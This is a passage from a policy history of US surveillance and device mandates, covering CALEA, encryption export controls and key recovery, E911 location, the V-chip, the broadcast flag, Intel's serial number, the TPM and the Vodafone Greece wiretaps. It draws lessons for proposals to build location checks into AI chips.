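Carriers were supposed to comply by October 1998. The FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 for all carriers because the equipment was not available, then gave about 1,000 of them until March 2001. Hundreds of those received further extensions, some until March 2002.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that by March 1998 no carrier had modified any equipment under the law and the FBI had paid nothing toward such changes. The office's later audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), reported that the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million to manufacturers but still had no agreements with carriers to install the software in the places that mattered most to police.

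In 2006 the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of switches on landline networks had the software turned on, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. On mobile networks the figure was about 50 per cent for switches from before 1995 and 90 per cent for newer ones. The FBI had concentrated on areas of high priority to police, so the software probably covered a larger share of investigations than of switches. But the landline figure is very low given that CALEA's first deadline had passed more than seven years earlier. For much of its first decade, the law was in force but only partly implemented, and many carriers had not yet had to do much.

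### Broadband and internet telephony

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to newer services. In August 2005 the FCC ruled that the law covered both companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

The FCC applied the 1994 law, CALEA, to broadband under a clause that let it treat a company as a carrier if its service was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if doing so was in the public interest. People who went online in 1994 usually dialled in over a telephone line, which CALEA covered, and broadband had since replaced that line. The FCC applied the law only to the part of broadband service that moves data, so storing email and hosting websites remained exempt.

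Providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply. The FCC's second order on the subject, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), explained how they could do so, for example by hiring a "trusted third party" to handle intercepts. Providers had to pay for new equipment themselves, and the FCC declined to create a national surcharge on customers' bills. As a 2007 column in Network World pointed out, this extension of the law came without the government money that had accompanied the original.

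Universities, through the American Council on Education, and other groups challenged the 2005 order. Verizon, which CALEA already bound as a telephone company, joined the case on the FCC's side, perhaps because it wanted its internet rivals to have the same obligations. The challengers had a strong argument, because the FCC had classified broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defined the term in almost the same words as CALEA. The Supreme Court had upheld that classification a year earlier.

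In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the order by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so one service could be partly covered and partly exempt. The judges did not have to decide whether this was the best reading, because under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a regulator that stretched a monitoring law today would be more likely to lose in court.

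Judge Harry Edwards dissented. He called the FCC's reading "utter gobbledygook", since the law defines an information service as one that works "via telecommunications". He argued that if the FCC could regulate the telecommunications part of every such service separately, nothing would be left of the exemption, and that an agency wanting more power should ask Congress for it. Edwards accepted that the FCC could have applied the law to internet telephony, which does the same job as an ordinary telephone, so his disagreement was over broadband.

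His dissent makes the best case that CALEA was extended beyond its original scope. In 1994 the committee had named internet service providers among the exempt companies and had written that the bill did not require "reengineering of the Internet". The FCC's defenders could point to another passage, in which the committee expected police to intercept internet traffic at the carrier that connected the customer to the telephone network. In that sense the 2005 order kept an old access point after the technology had changed. But it did so by placing duties on a new group of companies without a vote in Congress, even though the exemption had helped to get the law passed. The charge is largely fair, and anyone asked to accept a narrow mandate in exchange for exemptions can reasonably point out that this exemption lasted eleven years.

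### Why the law lasted

CALEA lasted partly because it was a statute. The Clinton administration could drop Clipper's design with a letter to a member of Congress, whereas ending CALEA would take another Act. When judges rejected the FCC's reasoning in 2000, the carriers' basic duties remained because they were written into the statute, and the agency had to try again. But a statute needs a majority, and the committee would not support the broader versions. Concessions therefore had to come first, and the statute then helped to preserve the bargain they had made possible.

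It also helped that the law applied to a regulated industry with a domestic network. Telephone companies had been helping with wiretaps for decades and already answered to the FCC. Because every carrier had the same duty, none had to fear losing customers to a rival without the feature. Clipper's buyers could choose another product, but telephone customers could not avoid CALEA by changing companies, and they would not have noticed the feature anyway. Five manufacturers made most of the equipment, so the FCC had few suppliers to deal with. The industry did sue over the details of the mandate and its cost, but it did not ask the court to strike down the whole law.

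The federal money probably mattered more for passing the law than for keeping it. It addressed the companies' most obvious objection in 1994, and in 2002 it helped the FCC justify the punch list. But the law survived its first years, when the FBI had paid nothing, and the extension to broadband survived without any federal funding. The promise of payment also slowed the work, because old switches could count as compliant until the government paid to modify them.

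Critics could reply that CALEA survived because carriers did not bear its full burden for years. The low compliance figures support this argument. Long delays gave companies less reason to campaign for repeal, and by the time the requirements took full effect, the software was becoming a normal part of new equipment. The security risks were also less visible until the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into American carriers' intercept systems.

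The most important reason was probably that police could already wiretap telephones. Supporters could present the law as a way to keep wiretaps that Congress had authorised since 1968, and opponents had to explain why new technology should take them away. The argument was powerful partly because it was flexible. The FCC treated the antennas that a mobile phone uses as equivalent to a landline number, even though the number shows only where a telephone is and the antennas can show where its owner has been. Supporters of tracking AI chips cannot make the same argument, because the US government has never had a general ability to see where chips go after they are sold.

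## Export licences, foreign markets and key recovery, 1995–2000

After Clipper, the Clinton administration relied mainly on export licences to get access to encryption keys. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, one for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that officials hoped that making exports easy for products with key recovery and hard for the rest would also change what Americans bought.

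Software companies, unlike the telephone companies covered by CALEA, had foreign competitors. Their experience is therefore the main historical test of the objection that foreign buyers will reject a product built to serve the US government.

### What key length means

Before 1996 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, and the dispute was over longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how quickly that number grows and how long an eavesdropper would need to try every key on a computer that can try all the 40-bit keys in one second.

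| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 18 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 194 days |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 10 billion billion years |

The computer is hypothetical, but the ratios are the same for any machine. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. That difference matters a great deal to a criminal with one computer but much less to a government with thousands, and it matters less each year as computers get faster. A 128-bit key, however, is too long to find by this kind of search.

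### What the government offered exporters

In August 1995 NIST invited companies to discuss easier exports for escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits. The *Draft Software Key Escrow Encryption Export Criteria* (1995) set out the terms in November. A product's escrowed encryption could not work until an approved agent held the key. The US government, or a foreign government that had a formal agreement with it, would certify the agents. The product could not encrypt a message more than once for extra strength, and its escrowed encryption could work only with other products that met the same terms. A buyer could therefore not have used it with most of the encryption already on the market. Critics could also ask why the keys needed a length limit if the police could obtain them.

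Vice President Gore announced a more generous offer on 1 October 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery for up to two years if they promised to build and sell products that had it, according to BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996). Each company had to submit a plan and would receive a six-month licence, which the government would renew if the company met its milestones. After two years, such exports would become illegal again. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length, and the keyholder could in some cases be part of the customer's own organisation. The government also moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls.

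Gore made the announcement within hours of Congress's expected adjournment. In his *Statement of Senator Leahy on the Administration's New Encryption Initiative* (1996), Senator Leahy, who had opposed Clipper, objected that nobody could settle the issue "by Executive fiat". President Clinton's executive order that November also set aside the provisions of export law on foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could already get a similar product from another country. Clinton said that public or judicial review of foreign availability would reveal classified information. Officials could still consider foreign products but did not have to.

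### The technical case against key recovery

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Matt Blaze, examined what key recovery would involve on the scale the government envisaged. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) started from what the police wanted in every scheme rather than assessing a particular one. The police wanted access to messages and stored files at any hour, without the user's knowledge, and Commerce Department rules required the keyholder to respond within two hours. The group argued that any such system needed a secret key or collection of keys that someone would have to guard for years and yet be able to produce almost immediately.

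Key recovery would create new points of attack. A thief who broke into a key recovery centre might be able to read the messages of all its customers, and a corrupt or blackmailed employee might do so without breaking in. Users could not watch for misuse because the system would hide each recovery from them. Some encrypted telephones destroyed their key at the end of each call, so nobody could steal it later. Key recovery would remove that protection because it requires someone to keep the means of decrypting the call.

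The scale of key recovery was also new. The authors expected thousands of products and keyholders, about 100 million internet users by 2000, and hundreds of billions of keys for individual calls, files and web sessions. The United States alone had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. For each request, a centre would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates it covered, then find the key, deliver it securely and record what it had done. Staff would have two hours to do all this, leaving little time to question a suspicious request.

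All this would be expensive. Centres would need trusted staff day and night, manufacturers would have to redesign their products, and governments would have to certify and inspect them. Splitting each key between two agents would make theft harder but at least double the agents' costs. Abelson and colleagues thought the total could reach many billions of dollars, but gave no detailed estimate.

In Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997), William Reinsch, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, replied that the paper "sets up a lot of straw men". He said the government did not plan one giant system and that businesses would develop several smaller ones, designed for electronic commerce rather than for the police. This answered the fear of a single central store of keys, but the paper had said its analysis applied equally to many separate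 systems. His reply also left in place the demand for secret access within two hours, which few businesses needed.

An NSA analyst later reached a similar view of the danger from insiders. In a study described in Nextgov's *NSA report details risks of key-recovery technology* (1998), the analyst called a rogue employee of a key recovery centre "the most formidable threat" and warned that police officers might also misuse their access. The NSA said the remaining risk would be minimal if designers took suitable precautions. Peter Neumann, one of the eleven authors, thought this unrealistic because the underlying computers and networks were insecure. Nobody built a worldwide system, so the cost forecast remained untested. But the critics had shown that the system the government wanted would be much harder to run than the spare-key services companies might buy for themselves.

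### Other governments decline to follow

Key recovery would help the police only if most people used it, so the United States needed other countries to adopt it. Reinsch predicted that most countries would, according to the news report *OECD Waffles* (1997). The White House had warned in *US Cryptography Policy* (1996) that if it lifted export controls immediately, trading partners might restrict imports of American encryption to protect their own security.

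The first large test came at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 29 member governments. Statewatch's *EU: OECD rejects US-UK-France plan* reports that members turned down an American proposal for key escrow that Britain and France supported. The guidelines they adopted on 27 March 1997 say that national policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or decrypted text. But the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) adds that this does not mean governments should, or should not, pass laws to provide that access. The guidelines also call for market-driven development and tell governments to avoid unjustified obstacles to trade.

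Both sides could therefore find support in the text. The Commerce Department later said, correctly, that the text allowed for a global system of key management, but the United States had wanted an endorsement. American software companies were also disappointed. Netscape's lawyer called an earlier draft "not helpful" because it did not support free markets strongly enough.

France had gone further than the United States by making key escrow compulsory. Under a law of July 1996, anyone using encryption stronger than 40 bits had to deposit their keys with approved third parties. In January 1999 the French government announced that it would abandon this system and raise the limit to 128 bits. It said the old rules no longer suited electronic trade and risked isolating France from its main partners, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It still wanted the police to have access, and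 planned to make people hand over decrypted documents when legal authorities demanded them, Tech Monitor reported. France gave up compulsory escrow in under three years, so the fact that Clipper was voluntary cannot fully explain why escrow failed.

The German government was "deeply divided" when the OECD adopted its guidelines, according to a news report that Young (1997) circulated. German companies had found a commercial opportunity in the American controls.

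### Counting the foreign competition

Brokat, a company founded in Stuttgart in 1994, sold software that gave German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. By September 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the president on encryption exports. Encryption brought in no more than 10 per cent of its revenue, so the American export rules had helped a competitor establish itself in a business much larger than encryption.

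In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) quoted that case and tried to measure the competition as a whole. They updated a survey that had run from 1993 to 1997, mainly by searching the web over three weeks. They also posted requests on technical mailing lists and looked through trade magazines and buyers' guides.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
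|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| British products | 119 | 139 |
| German products | 76 | 104 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, such as triple DES. The researchers also identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption. Researchers at an American security company had bought or downloaded some of the foreign products over the years and judged them comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

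The count is good evidence that alternatives existed but weak evidence of how much they sold, because an obscure free program and a leading commercial product each count as one. A quick search would also miss some products, and some of the 149 additions may have been on sale before 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, though readers could check the published list.

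The survey also collected foreign companies' advertisements. Utimaco, another German company, promised customers that no national escrow requirement could weaken its products. Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised "no backdoors". Most American products had no key recovery, but the policy damaged their reputation too. The president's advisory committee reported that foreign governments and companies were telling customers that all American products contained a way in for the US government.

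The administration disputed the scale of the problem. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) said in its report on the controls, *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, that American encryption was generally better and still dominated the world market. In the 1998 fiscal year the bureau approved exports worth about $2 billion and refused applications worth $2 million. But those figures leave out customers who bought elsewhere before an American company applied for a licence. The report also conceded that hardly any customers tested a product's encryption before buying it. They chose by price, features and advertised strength, so an American product with a 40-bit label could lose a sale even if it was better made.

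### The government gives way

The administration retreated in stages. In May 1997 it allowed banks to give customers abroad home-banking software with keys of any length. In September 1998 it announced that companies exporting 56-bit products would no longer need a plan for key recovery, which had been the central condition of Gore's 1996 offer. It also allowed more sales of stronger encryption to businesses in fields such as insurance and health.

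The main change came a year later, in rules that the administration announced in September 1999 and published in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to private customers after a technical review. The rules excluded seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Companies could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but needed a licence to sell those governments other encryption, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Fact Sheet* (2000). Programmers could publish open-source code without a review if they told the government where to find it.

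The government lost the built-in feature but kept many of its export controls on encryption. The policy was still based on advance review, reports on some sales and licences for sensitive government customers, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Officials could use these requirements to learn what companies were selling without making those companies add anything to the product.

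Foreign substitutes gave companies their best argument for changing the rules, but George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* can only have hastened the last step. It was presented to Congress on 10 June 1999, three months before the announcement and two years after the government had begun to retreat. The survey says that the project "arguably" led to changes in the rules, which is about as much as the timing supports.

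Lobbyists used the argument to press for change through Congress. Legislators proposed bills to relax the controls in 1997 and 1998, but neither chamber voted on them. By 1999 five House committees had reported versions of an encryption bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved another. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that none became law. The administration still had a reason to relax the controls before Congress did, because it could keep the review and reporting requirements, which Congress might have removed.

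The courts probably had a narrower influence. In 1997 a federal judge in California ruled against parts of the controls in a free-speech case, and other challenges followed. These cases threatened restrictions on publishing source code, which may partly explain why the new rules treated such code so leniently. They did much less to establish a company's right to export finished products.

The evidence suggests that foreign competition and congressional pressure together ended the policy, which other governments' refusal to adopt escrow had made hard to defend. Nobody had shown that American companies were losing a large share of the world market, but a credible threat of losses was enough, partly because the administration had created the conditions by regulation and could end them without a vote in Congress.

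### Where AI chips differ

Encryption was unusually easy to replace. The Cato Institute pointed out at the time that anyone outside the United States could download the source code for most popular strong ciphers free of charge. A small company could then turn that code into a product. Advanced AI chips are harder to replace because very few factories can make them, so a buyer who dislikes an American monitoring feature may have to accept it or use slower chips, at least until Chinese manufacturers catch up.

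Location checks also depend less on foreign cooperation than key recovery did. Key recovery was of little use to the police if criminals could buy foreign software without it. A location check on American-designed chips could help find diverted ones even if no other country adopted such checks, because those are the chips the export rules are meant to control.

The damage to reputation could be much the same, however. Few buyers can inspect a chip for hidden functions, just as few could judge a cipher, and both competitors and governments can exploit the doubt. In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on, and Indian officials considered making banks buy local products, according to Hoffman and colleagues. Chinese officials raised suspicions about Nvidia's chips in 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking them.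 A government can advise against American products before local ones are as good, and the resulting orders help its own manufacturers improve.

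## Location, ratings, copy control and serial numbers in consumer devices, 1996–2007

Clipper, CALEA and key recovery all gave officials access to what people said or wrote, and the people under surveillance gained nothing from it. In the same years, American regulators and companies added other features to consumer devices that located callers, filtered television, restricted copying or identified computers. Of the five best-documented features, only emergency-call location was a monitoring mandate in the full sense. The other four help to distinguish factors that were hard to separate in the earlier cases, such as legal compulsion, industry support and usefulness to the owner.

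### Locating people who call 911

When someone dialled 911, the American emergency number, from a landline, the operator could usually see the address. Calls from mobile phones came without an address, and the caller might not know where they were. The FCC's *Compatibility of Wireless Services With Enhanced 911* (1996) required mobile carriers, by April 1998, to pass on the caller's number and the location of the antenna that had picked up the call. By October 2001 they had to supply the caller's latitude and longitude, to within 125 metres in 67 per cent of cases.

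A carrier can locate a phone by comparing its signal at three or more antennas, or the phone can find its own position by satellite. The original rules suited the first method, so the FCC (1999) revised them to let the second compete. Carriers that chose the satellite method had to get location-capable phones to 95 per cent of their customers by the end of 2005.

The accuracy rules have become stricter since then. The table compares the original requirement with the rules for national carriers as of August 2026, from *911 Service* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

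| Rule | Required accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original rule, due in 2001 | 125 metres for 67% of calls |
| Outdoor tests, position found by the network | 100 metres for 67% of calls, 300 metres for 90% |
| Outdoor tests, position found by the phone | 50 metres for 67% of calls, 150 metres for 90% |
| All mobile calls, including indoor ones | Street address and room or apartment, or 50 metres, for 80% of calls |
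| Height | 3 metres up or down for 80% of calls from capable phones |

Since 2010, carriers have had to meet the outdoor standards in each county or call-centre area, so they can't offset bad results in one place with good results in another.

The FCC took the timetable from an agreement between the carriers' trade association and public safety organisations. A carrier did not have to locate callers until a local call centre asked for the information and could use it, and until there was some way to recover the cost. Rural carriers still wanted an exemption because they had few customers to share the expense. In 2000, after further petitions, the FCC postponed the first deliveries of location-capable phones by seven months.

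The *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999* made 911 the national emergency number. The duty to locate callers stayed in the FCC's rules, but the Act restricted what carriers could do with that information. A carrier could give a caller's location to the emergency services, to companies helping them, and, if someone's life or safety was at risk, to close family or a guardian. For most other purposes, it first needed the customer's express permission. The Act also gave mobile carriers at least as much protection from lawsuits over emergency calls as local telephone companies had.

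Carriers gave 911 operators much the same antenna location that a privacy group had tried to keep out of the CALEA standard. But 911 callers wanted someone to have it, the benefit was easy to see, and the rules required carriers to report a location only when the phone's owner asked for help. Privacy groups still support the feature. *Comments of Public Knowledge and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), filed with the FCC, says that precise location data helps people get emergency services quickly.

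The feature has not always worked as intended. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) credits the rules of the previous decade with significant improvements, but finds that call centres often cannot use the height information, because carriers give height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface and few centres can convert that into a floor number. The national carriers also abandoned a planned database of indoor Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons, and very few calls arrive with an exact address. Even so, the mandate has expanded over nearly thirty years. The FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024) added a requirement to use the caller's location when choosing which call centre receives the call.

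Limits on the use of location data need enforcement, however. In April 2024 the FCC fined the large carriers nearly $200 million for sharing access to customers' locations without consent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the fines on AT&T and Verizon by eight votes to one, according to The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*. *FCC to Supreme Court* (Neenan, 2026) reported that T-Mobile was still contesting its penalties that September. The fines concerned location data in general rather than the 911 system, but they show how much commercial use a company may find for information it holds for another reason.

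Emergency location is the best precedent for a durable location mandate, which neither Clipper nor CALEA provides. It applies less well to AI chips, because a phone's owner may need an ambulance, whereas a data centre gains little from proving to the US government that its chips are where they should be. The closest equivalent would be a benefit attached to the location check, such as a faster export licence or help in recovering stolen chips.

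### The V-chip

The V-chip also offered owners a benefit, but most ignored it. Congress required it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 so that parents could block violent or sexual programmes. Networks rate their programmes and send the rating with the broadcast. Parents use a password to choose which ratings to allow, and the set blocks the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, two-thirds of parents said they were very concerned about how much inappropriate content children saw in the media. The networks at first attacked the plan as a threat to free speech, but in 1996 they agreed to write the ratings themselves.

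Since January 2000, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more has had to include a V-chip, though parents need not use it. The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001), a health research organisation, surveyed 800 parents by telephone in the early summer of 2001. Forty per cent owned a set with a V-chip, but only 17 per cent of those owners, or 7 per cent of all parents, were using it to block programmes.

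Part of the explanation is that many owners didn't know they had a V-chip. The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips* reported that more than 80 per cent of parents either had no V-chip or were unaware of having one. Since 60 per cent had no V-chip, about half of the owners must have been unaware of theirs. Among the parents who did know, more than a third used it, a much higher share than the headline figure. But more than half of parents had taken the easier option of consulting the ratings themselves to decide what their children could watch. Forty per cent thought the networks' ratings were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents Divided on Kids and TV* (2001), and so had another reason not to let the ratings control the set.

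The survey came only eighteen months after the requirement took full effect, when many families still had older televisions. As families replaced those sets, almost every home would have gained a V-chip, but that alone would not have led parents to set one up.

The V-chip mandate is therefore one of those that are in force but little used. Low use did not threaten it, because manufacturers had already designed the chip into their sets and owners who ignored it lost nothing. Legislators also had little to gain from repealing a law meant to protect children. CALEA is a less clear example of a mandate lasting despite low use, because police had a strong interest in using its features once carriers installed them. The law could require the V-chip in televisions, but its use depended on parents. A location check on AI chips would likewise depend on officials to read the results and act on them.

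### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a digital code inside a television broadcast. A receiver that detected the code had to stop its owner from redistributing the programme, for example over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC ordered makers to build this function into digital televisions, computers with television tuners and similar devices from 1 July 2005.

Unlike the other mandates, the broadcast flag had powerful companies asking for it. Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* reports that it grew largely out of technical work in the private sector. Film studios and broadcasters argued that without copy protection, the best programmes would move from free television to pay channels. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* reported that Viacom, which owned CBS, threatened to stop broadcasting the network's programmes in high definition. The FCC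 accepted that mass copying of such broadcasts was "not imminent" but thought it should act before the copying began.

Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to object to the flag. Critics said that it would cost money, hold back new products and fail to stop copying. The television maker Philips and others argued that the FCC had no power to impose it. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the rule but also had doubts about the FCC's power, and hoped that a court would review the rule before it took effect.

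Nine library and consumer groups challenged the broadcast flag rule in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. They first had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. A librarian at North Carolina State University explained that her library helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for students on a distance-learning course. This use was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it. On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply, the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck down the rule.

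Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the FCC had named no specific law that let it regulate what a television did with a programme after receiving it.
2. The FCC relied instead on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to make rules that support its other duties. To use this power, it had to show that the rule covered communication by wire or radio, and that the rule helped it to carry out a duty from Congress.
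3. The flag had no effect until the broadcast was over. By then the television was no longer receiving a communication, so the rule failed the first condition.

The judges wrote that the rules were "ancillary to nothing". They pointed out that the FCC had never claimed such a power in seventy years. When Congress had wanted the agency to regulate television sets, it had passed narrow laws, including one in 1962 on the channels a set must receive and another on the V-chip.

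Judge Harry Edwards wrote the opinion in the flag case. A year later he dissented in the CALEA broadband case, where his colleagues at least had a statute to interpret. The FCC asked for deference under the *Chevron* doctrine in both cases. In the flag case the judges refused, because an agency is entitled to deference only where Congress has given it authority. The flag would therefore have failed even without *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court later abandoned.

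TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported that broadcasters promised to ask Congress for the missing authority. Congress never passed the law they wanted. After the ruling, opponents only had to stop a bill rather than overturn a rule.

Neither Clipper nor CALEA could have tested this point, because Clipper was voluntary and CALEA was a statute. The FCC had revived the CALEA punch list by giving better reasons, but no explanation could have saved the broadcast flag. Emergency-call location also began as an FCC rule, but it was probably much safer legally because it governed calls in progress on networks that the FCC licensed. The flag's failure is a strong argument for giving any mandate on AI chips a clear basis in statute, even if an agency and part of the industry would be content without one.

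### Intel's serial number

Intel announced in January 1999 that its next processor, the Pentium III, would contain a unique number that software could read. The company programmed the number into the chip during manufacture, so it identified the processor and, in effect, the computer (Shimpi, 1999, *Intel Pentium III*). No government had asked for the number. In a question-and-answer sheet for computer makers, which The Register (2000) published, Intel said companies could use the number to track their machines, and online shops could use it with a password to check who a customer was.

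Privacy groups saw the serial number as a way to track people across the internet. An editorial by MicroDesign Resources (1999), a chip-industry publisher, described how this might happen. A website could ask to run a small program on a visitor's computer. If the visitor agreed, the program could read the number, and sites that shared their records could then build a detailed profile. A visitor who refused would keep the number private but might lose other functions of the site. Intel also offered a utility that switched the number off.

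The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) launched a website called Big Brother Inside and a boycott with two other groups, Junkbusters and Privacy International. Steve May, a Republican state representative in Arizona, planned a bill to ban the chip from sale there, according to The Newtown Bee. Intel dismissed the boycotters as "three of the more extreme privacy organizations", but it disabled the feature soon after the boycott began.

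In April 2000 an anonymous source at Intel said the next processor would not have the serial number. A management committee had decided that the benefits "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us", according to a news report circulated on the mailing list Politech. Intel confirmed the decision on 4 May but told The Register that it had "absolutely nothing to do with privacy concerns". The Register blamed both suspicious customers and software companies that had shown little interest. These explanations are compatible, because Intel would have had a reason to put up with the bad publicity if banks and shops had come to depend on the number.

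The boycott succeeded even though the feature gave no access to messages and reported nothing to the state, so it helps test the claim that people object only to features that expose content. A number that stays the same on every website can reveal a good deal about a person once someone links it to a name. Intel's utility did not end the objections, partly because users had to trust the company that had added the number.

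Intel was also free to drop the serial number, and did so after sixteen months. A legal mandate would have changed its incentives, because AMD, which sold compatible processors without a serial number, would have had to add one too. The type of customer also seems to have mattered. Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors, which went mainly into workstations and servers, and it did not face a comparable boycott. Companies want to keep track of their equipment, and buyers of AI chips are more like Sun's customers than Intel's. Their concern would more likely be who reads the serial number than whether the chip has one.

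### The Trusted Platform Module

In 1999, the year of the boycott, Intel joined Microsoft, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq in an alliance to design a more ambitious security feature, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a small chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that stores encryption keys and records which software a computer loads as it starts. No government required it in consumer computers, and for years it spread as a feature that owners could leave switched off.

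The record depends on a hash, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Before the computer runs each piece of start-up software, it sends that software's fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds and hashes the result:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next piece of software)

Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, produces a different final value. Software cannot set the value back without restarting the computer. The TPM can withhold the key to an encrypted disk unless the value matches the expected one, so a thief who tampers with a laptop's start-up software cannot unlock its files. The TPM can also sign the value and send it to someone else. This is called remote attestation, and several proposals for AI chips are based on it.

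Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had co-written the 1997 paper on key recovery, warned that software companies and publishers could use remote attestation to control what people ran on their own machines. A website or a film service might refuse any computer with unapproved software. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing". Remote attestation also raised a privacy problem, because each TPM contains a unique key that could have been used to identify a computer, like the Pentium serial number. The designers allowed the TPM to sign with separate keys, and later added a way to prove that a signature comes from a genuine TPM without revealing which one.

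Owners had a use for the chip that did not depend on attestation. From 2007, Windows Vista could use it to protect an encrypted disk, which appealed to companies worried about lost laptops. That year the US Defense Department began requiring a TPM in the new computers it bought, wherever one was available. Government purchasing had failed to establish Clipper, but buyers of computers with a TPM kept their own keys.

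From 2016, Microsoft required makers of new Windows 10 computers to include version 2.0 of the TPM. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially required the same version. Most recent computers already had it by then, but many owners complained, largely because Microsoft was declaring working computers obsolete. Anderson's warning about control was partly right, since a private company had ended the owner's choice, but the wholesale lockout of unapproved software that he feared has not happened on ordinary PCs.

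The Chinese government did not want to depend on this design. It already restricted foreign encryption products, and in 2007 it published specifications for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used Chinese ciphers. Computer makers could fit that module in machines for the Chinese market. TPM 2.0, released in 2014, could also support Chinese ciphers, so the same basic design could serve China and other markets.

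The TPM is the clearest example of a voluntary feature that became hard to avoid, which is what the Clinton administration had hoped would happen with Clipper. It took about twenty years and a use that buyers valued. China's response shows that a government may accept a function but insist on its own version of the hardware. Making its own version was easier with a small, cheap security module than it would be with a competitive AI chip.

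## Breached wiretap systems and phone makers that refused, 2004–2026

By the early 2000s, telephone exchanges in many countries had built-in wiretap functions, and intruders began to use them. Critics of Clipper and key recovery had predicted such failures. The breaches show whether a security failure can end a mandate already in force. Telephone carriers had argued about the cost and details of wiretap rules but had accepted the basic duty. In the later disputes over smartphones, Apple and other phone makers, which sold the same products worldwide, sometimes refused outright.

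### The Vodafone Greece taps

From about the start of August 2004 until March 2005, someone tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, members of his family, the mayor of Athens, senior defence and foreign ministry officials, and members of the main opposition party. No court has established who was responsible.

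According to Spinellis, a Greek computer scientist who studied the case, the intruders had put rogue software into the network's exchange that exploited its lawful intercept function. The exchange could already copy calls for the police, so the intruders did not have to build that capability themselves. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) blame Vodafone for much of what went wrong afterwards in *Atina Olayı*, the Turkish edition of their technical account. The company lost important log files. It also removed the rogue software as soon as it found it, which warned the intruders and gave them a chance to escape. In December 2006, Vodafone was fined €76 million.

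Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, saw the case as evidence that wiretap functions in networks attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another American security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis had found severely lacking. Blaze's point suggests that governments should remove the function, while Bellovin's suggests that they can keep it with better records and safeguards.

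Governments kept requiring wiretap functions even after the Greek case showed that one could be turned against a head of government. The Greek government made the taps public in February 2006, but this did not slow the spread of the American mandate. Later that year, the FCC issued its second order applying CALEA to broadband, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension.

### The Snowden disclosures and foreign sales

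In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance. Some described the PRISM programme, through which the NSA used legal orders to obtain foreigners' data from American internet companies. Because this access was authorised, PRISM is weak evidence about whether built-in features are secure. It is better evidence of how foreign customers react when they learn that a product gives the US government access.

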